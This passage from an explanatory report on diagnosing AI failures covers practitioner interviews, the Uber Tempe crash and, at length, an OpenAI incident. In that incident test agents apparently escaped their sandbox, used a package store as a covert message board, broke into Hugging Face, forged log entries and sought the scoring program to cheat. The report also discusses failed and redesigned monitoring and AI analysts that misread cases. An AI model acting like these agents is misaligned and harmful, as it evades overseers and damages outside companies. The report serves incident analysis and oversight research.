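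People may also fail to ask for something because they don't know it exists. In the interviews by Balayn and colleagues, a few practitioners wished for a tool to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model, although such tools, called saliency maps, were already common in research. Others wanted statistics on the objects in misclassified images, or a way to ask in words whether the model had learned a known bad clue, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray.

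Most participants used saliency maps to communicate about a model's performance, for example with clients. The finance engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study likewise used monitoring data to explain a fall in performance to others, but doubted that the data could have prevented it. Demand for explanation tools may therefore come partly from the need to justify a system rather than to find its faults.

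Balayn and colleagues also found that practitioners often didn't test whether the cause they suspected was the real one. The study's invented model identified rooms for blind people. Its training pictures came from the web, where rooms tend to look tidy and professionally lit, and some contained misleading clues, such as televisions that appeared only in living rooms. Most participants proposed a cause and would have gone straight to changing the data or retraining the model. Only three of the 18 described a separate test, such as hiding part of an image to see whether the prediction changed. Among those with moderate or extensive experience of vision models, 75% discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

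The interviews describe what engineers said they would do, because nobody in the study ran the model. At work, engineers might run tests they didn't mention, or skip careful tests they described if they were under pressure.

### What interviews miss

Engineers can describe only the failures that someone noticed. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a code change that would have reversed the labels in the training data. A reviewer caught it by reading the code. The engineer thought it would otherwise have been almost impossible to discover, because it would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Other companies may well have had similar bugs that nobody noticed.

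Forum posts depend less on memory than interviews do, since developers often write them while they are stuck. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classifies bugs in agents using posts from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. Such posts are a useful check on interviews, but they also miss failures that developers don't know about.

The fact that engineers say they need something also doesn't show that having it would improve diagnosis. Their complaints about false alarms are good evidence that they find them exhausting, but not that halving the number of alerts would lead them to catch more real failures. Similarly, engineers compare failures with successful cases by hand, but this doesn't show that automating the comparison would improve diagnosis. People can also like an explanation that doesn't help them, as in the experiment with rewritten Python errors.

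*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), which appears to draw on the same 18 interviews as Shankar and colleagues, reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview and that later interviews confirmed them. Interviewing a few more engineers of the same kind would therefore probably have added little, but people whom the researchers did not recruit might have raised other themes.

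The people interviewed and surveyed include many operators. Shankar and colleagues recruited engineers responsible for developing and retraining models as well as monitoring them. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams whose agents had already reached real users, mostly in the Americas, and found many survey respondents through professional networks and events for agent builders. Companies that abandoned an agent because they could not diagnose its failures are therefore largely missing. Operators who did not build the system are also largely missing, although they probably need more help from its records than the people who built it.

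The interviews also leave out some of the people who check agents. Pan and colleagues interviewed the engineers who built the insurance agent, but not the nurses who review its work. Non-engineers can have very different needs. For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten user interface designers, who found it slow and difficult to discover a model's limits in advance. Designers often lacked both technical knowledge of AI and tools they could use without it. A link to the raw trace, which would suit an engineer, might not help them much.

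None of the four main studies set out to interview people harmed by an AI system's failure. These people may have evidence that the operator lacks. In the printer case, the customer knew before the run began which order to keep, but the agent's transcript does not contain that information.

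## Incident reports

After a serious failure, investigators can compare the operator's records with those of the people or companies the failure harmed, which none of the interview studies did. They also know how the failure ended, so they can ask what each log contained, who had read it and when. The longest case in this section is about OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. An older case better shows how much investigators can learn from a detailed log.

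### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

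| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path |

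"Static" means that the software predicted that she would stay where she was. It normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it did not use them whenever it changed the object's classification. Two successive positions are enough to calculate a velocity, as with the cart in the theory section, and the car's sensors had supplied many. When a classification lasted, the software treated a vehicle or bicycle in a lane as travelling along it, so it predicted that she would move with the traffic in the next lane, although she was walking across the road.

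Because the entries have times, we can estimate the last moment when the software could have started braking and stopped before the impact. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From 45 mph, the car would travel 25.9 metres while the braking built up and another 16.5 metres before it stopped. At 45 mph, the car covers that total of about 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking at least that long before the impact. The last classification in the timeline before that moment is a bicycle in the next lane.

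The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, to avoid braking violently on a false alarm. That left 0.2 seconds to brake before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

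The operator was the only person who could have stepped in. A camera facing her recorded her looking down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Uber could check afterwards how its operators had behaved, but NTSB found that it rarely did. Regular checks might have revealed inattentive operators before anyone died.

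The recordings showed what the software predicted and where the operator was looking, but choosing which to call the cause was a judgement, since the log was consistent with either. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause, with weaknesses in Uber's safety work as contributing factors. An engineer repairing the software would probably start with the positions it had disregarded, and Uber did change that part after the crash. The timeline doesn't explain why the classification kept changing.

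The NTSB relied on Uber for much of this evidence. Uber supplied a summary of the software's data and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor readings. An Uber manager also belonged to the investigating group. But the NTSB also had phone records, data from the recorders Volvo built into the car, and its own inspection of the vehicle.

### Three faults at once at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had made Claude's answers worse. Overlapping faults are hard to diagnose because fixing one doesn't stop the complaints. Suppose three hypothetical faults spoil 3%, 2% and 1% of answers. Repairing the worst one only halves the number of bad answers, so an engineer could easily conclude that the repair had failed. If the faults have different symptoms, the obvious way to tell them apart is to read the bad answers side by side.

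Anthropic's engineers couldn't freely read users' conversations, because the company's privacy rules limited their access, and this slowed the diagnosis. Logging more conversations would not have solved the problem, since the engineers still would have needed permission to read them. A company in this position can ask affected users for permission, but only after they complain. It can also send its own test questions to the live service, but these reveal a fault only if they trigger it.

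### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Privacy was less of an obstacle in OpenAI's case, because the agents were taking a test rather than talking to customers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network. They used the store to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

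OpenAI describes three alerts in its technical report on the incident, two before the break-in and one after it.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A scan for open network ports inside the research network | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
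| 5 July | An outage of Artifactory after heavy use by agents | Someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual API calls connected with Artifactory's accounts | The activity came from an ExploitGym run | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

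The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders identified the test, the message board and the use of Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. A port scan may not have looked very alarming in a test where agents are supposed to attack software. An internal team had also seen an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that team told the responders.

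The next alert came eight days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed, or how significant the agents' communication was. The responders of 27 June had already found the board, but that information had not reached the leaders who needed it. OpenAI then repaired the package store but did not address the agents' use of it to communicate. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

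OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, more than eight days after agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. That alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the discovery depended partly on luck.

Hugging Face had announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the incident. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory.

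The matching credentials were only suggestive, because agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The network name and the outside account are much harder to explain by coincidence. Neither company could have made this comparison from its own records.

All three alerts came from the infrastructure: a port scan, an outage and some API calls. None came from the agents' reasoning text, although the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI already had programs that monitored reasoning text, but had mainly used them on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research tests.

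### Changes to monitoring and response

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. The monitors check the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the order of events for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

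The pause rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June, because it requires staff to have a reason for letting a run continue, and the staff on duty then apparently needed a reason to stop it. Nobody could have called the June alert false, because the agents were using Artifactory in ways that OpenAI had not intended. However, OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, and it isn't clear whether the rule would also apply to an alert from a network tool.

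OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The timing is plausible, because agents had been using the new message board for about two and a half days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI doesn't describe a test that supports the claim, and people who set up a monitor after an incident already know what it should look for. A page also has no effect if the person who receives it decides, as in June, that the run can continue.

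OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the new monitors either. The rate matters a great deal when a test involves tens of thousands of agents, because staff must pause the activity unless they can dismiss an alert within half an hour. In a related experiment, OpenAI applied auto-review to some runs from the incident. Auto-review is a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky tool calls. OpenAI reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of those runs. This preliminary result doesn't show how often auto-review would interrupt harmless work.

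The planned changes to incident response address the gap between 27 June and 5 July more directly. OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding could require several specialist teams. A new protocol will define severity levels and the response each requires. Triggers will include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify an affected company or approve a restart. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published its report.

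### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during three visits to its offices, totalling six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to analyse the data.

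They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' original reasoning text. The board's 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The transcripts gave evidence of the agents' motives, which could hardly be learned from network logs. In the hour when the most agents joined the attack, 97 of 100 expressed interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scoring program was the main motive for around 60% of them, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. An AI analyst produced these counts, and the team had no time to check them carefully. The experiments with planted hints also showed that a written motive may not be the real cause of an action.

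Other evidence explains why the agents were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. That is higher than 22%, but both figures could be right because an agent can sometimes get the correct answer in a way the creators didn't intend.

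### Checking whether the record was complete

The team initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents whose part in the attack looked different. To test the selection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later found six. After repeating the test on a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that these transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

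For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that interacted with the board. The team repeated its test with 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. It believes that it identified the agent behind another six. (The rows of the published table add up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

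The team concludes from this that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. If 99 out of 100 is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, so "well over" is a little strong. The test also covers only the main board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on that board would not have affected the result.

Other investigators could easily copy this check. The printer shop, for example, could take 100 random cancellations from its order table and look for a transcript of each. If ten are missing, the shop knows its transcripts are incomplete before it draws conclusions from them.

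A complete record can still be inaccurate. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. The team thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board's entries but couldn't rule it out. Hash chaining, with copies held elsewhere, would have exposed later changes. The team also found false entries that agents had created in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

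### Missing times and a missing model

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these timestamps within the time and computing power available. Without them, the team couldn't put the actions of different agents in order, so it couldn't tell which agents had started a project and which had joined later. A default OpenTelemetry trace, by contrast, times every operation but leaves out the text.

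Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the time of each entry. They looked for entries where a tool had given an agent the current time, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced in time. For example, if an agent received the time 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 260, they would date entry 230 to 14:05. This estimate can be badly wrong if one command took most of the ten minutes.

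To check the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the check is less informative about long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for them, and the estimates were within a few minutes of these. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack through a day, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

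The team also couldn't question or rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had built this model only for internal research, deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't get even the imperfect evidence that a rerun can provide. For instance, they couldn't give the model a solvable task and see whether it still joined the message board.

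OpenAI measured how often agents broke into systems outside their task, first with the simple instructions it uses for research tests and then with the harness and system prompt of its coding product. In preliminary results, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level with the product setup. Since OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the result doesn't show which caused the drop. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used.

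### AI analysts in a real investigation

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. If each transcript had two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. The team therefore used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these agents often directed further agents. The model also searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour.

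Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about how unreliable these analysts were:

- One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.
- The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings.

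The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team then asked another analyst, running on the same model, to review the case. It made the same kind of mistake, replying that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

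Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They expect their report still contains others but have no estimate of how many. They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it was partly investigating its own behaviour. A model from another company would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have agreed to share the transcripts with it.

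Some of the results deserve more trust than others because they are easier to check. If an analyst claims that a particular action produced a message, a person can open the transcript and compare the text. A claim about an agent's main motive is much harder to check because it requires judgement and a good deal of surrounding text.

The AI analysts still made the investigation possible in the time available. The credits came to roughly $300 per transcript, far less than 100 hours of a researcher's time would cost. But few investigators could spend $400,000 on one incident, and this team also needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

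### Hindsight and control of the evidence

The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the break-in. Judging the advice fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff had received and how many of those had mattered, but OpenAI doesn't give these figures. Letting the run continue was an understandable mistake if the staff had investigated 200 port scans from security tests and found them all harmless, but it would be much harder to defend if this was the first time they had found agents using a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

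The causes OpenAI names are also judgements made afterwards. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents that drew the model away from its goal. Each of these probably contributed, but a single incident can't show whether the attack would have happened without one of them. The same problem applies to the Tempe crash, where either an attentive operator or software that kept its tracking history might have prevented the death.

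Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of the alerts. OpenAI says that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it doesn't say whether these included the handling of the alerts. The agreement with Wijk and colleagues limited them to seven questions about the agents and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the alert of 19 July. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation, its planned changes and the effectiveness of its safeguards. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The report describes the alert of 27 June in its text but omits it from the table of key events, so the table doesn't show that staff had investigated the agents two weeks before the break-in.

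OpenAI also decided what the outside team could see and publish. The team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. After the first visit, it proposed a broader set that would allow a better test of completeness, but offered to continue with the existing data if its report could state the limitations. OpenAI initially chose the second option, then supplied the broader set two weeks later. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its conclusions would have rested on transcripts containing less than a third of the relevant activity.

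Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and general terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details such as how often the agents' environments had restarted. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mark in the text. Readers can't verify this, but most companies' incident reports offer less assurance.

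A harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues say this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, though they stand by their findings. Such an influence is harder for readers to see than a deleted passage. NTSB had evidence from outside Uber, whereas Wijk and colleagues had very little from outside OpenAI, apart from Hugging Face's public timeline, which, like the transcripts, shows that the agents lost their access on 13 July.
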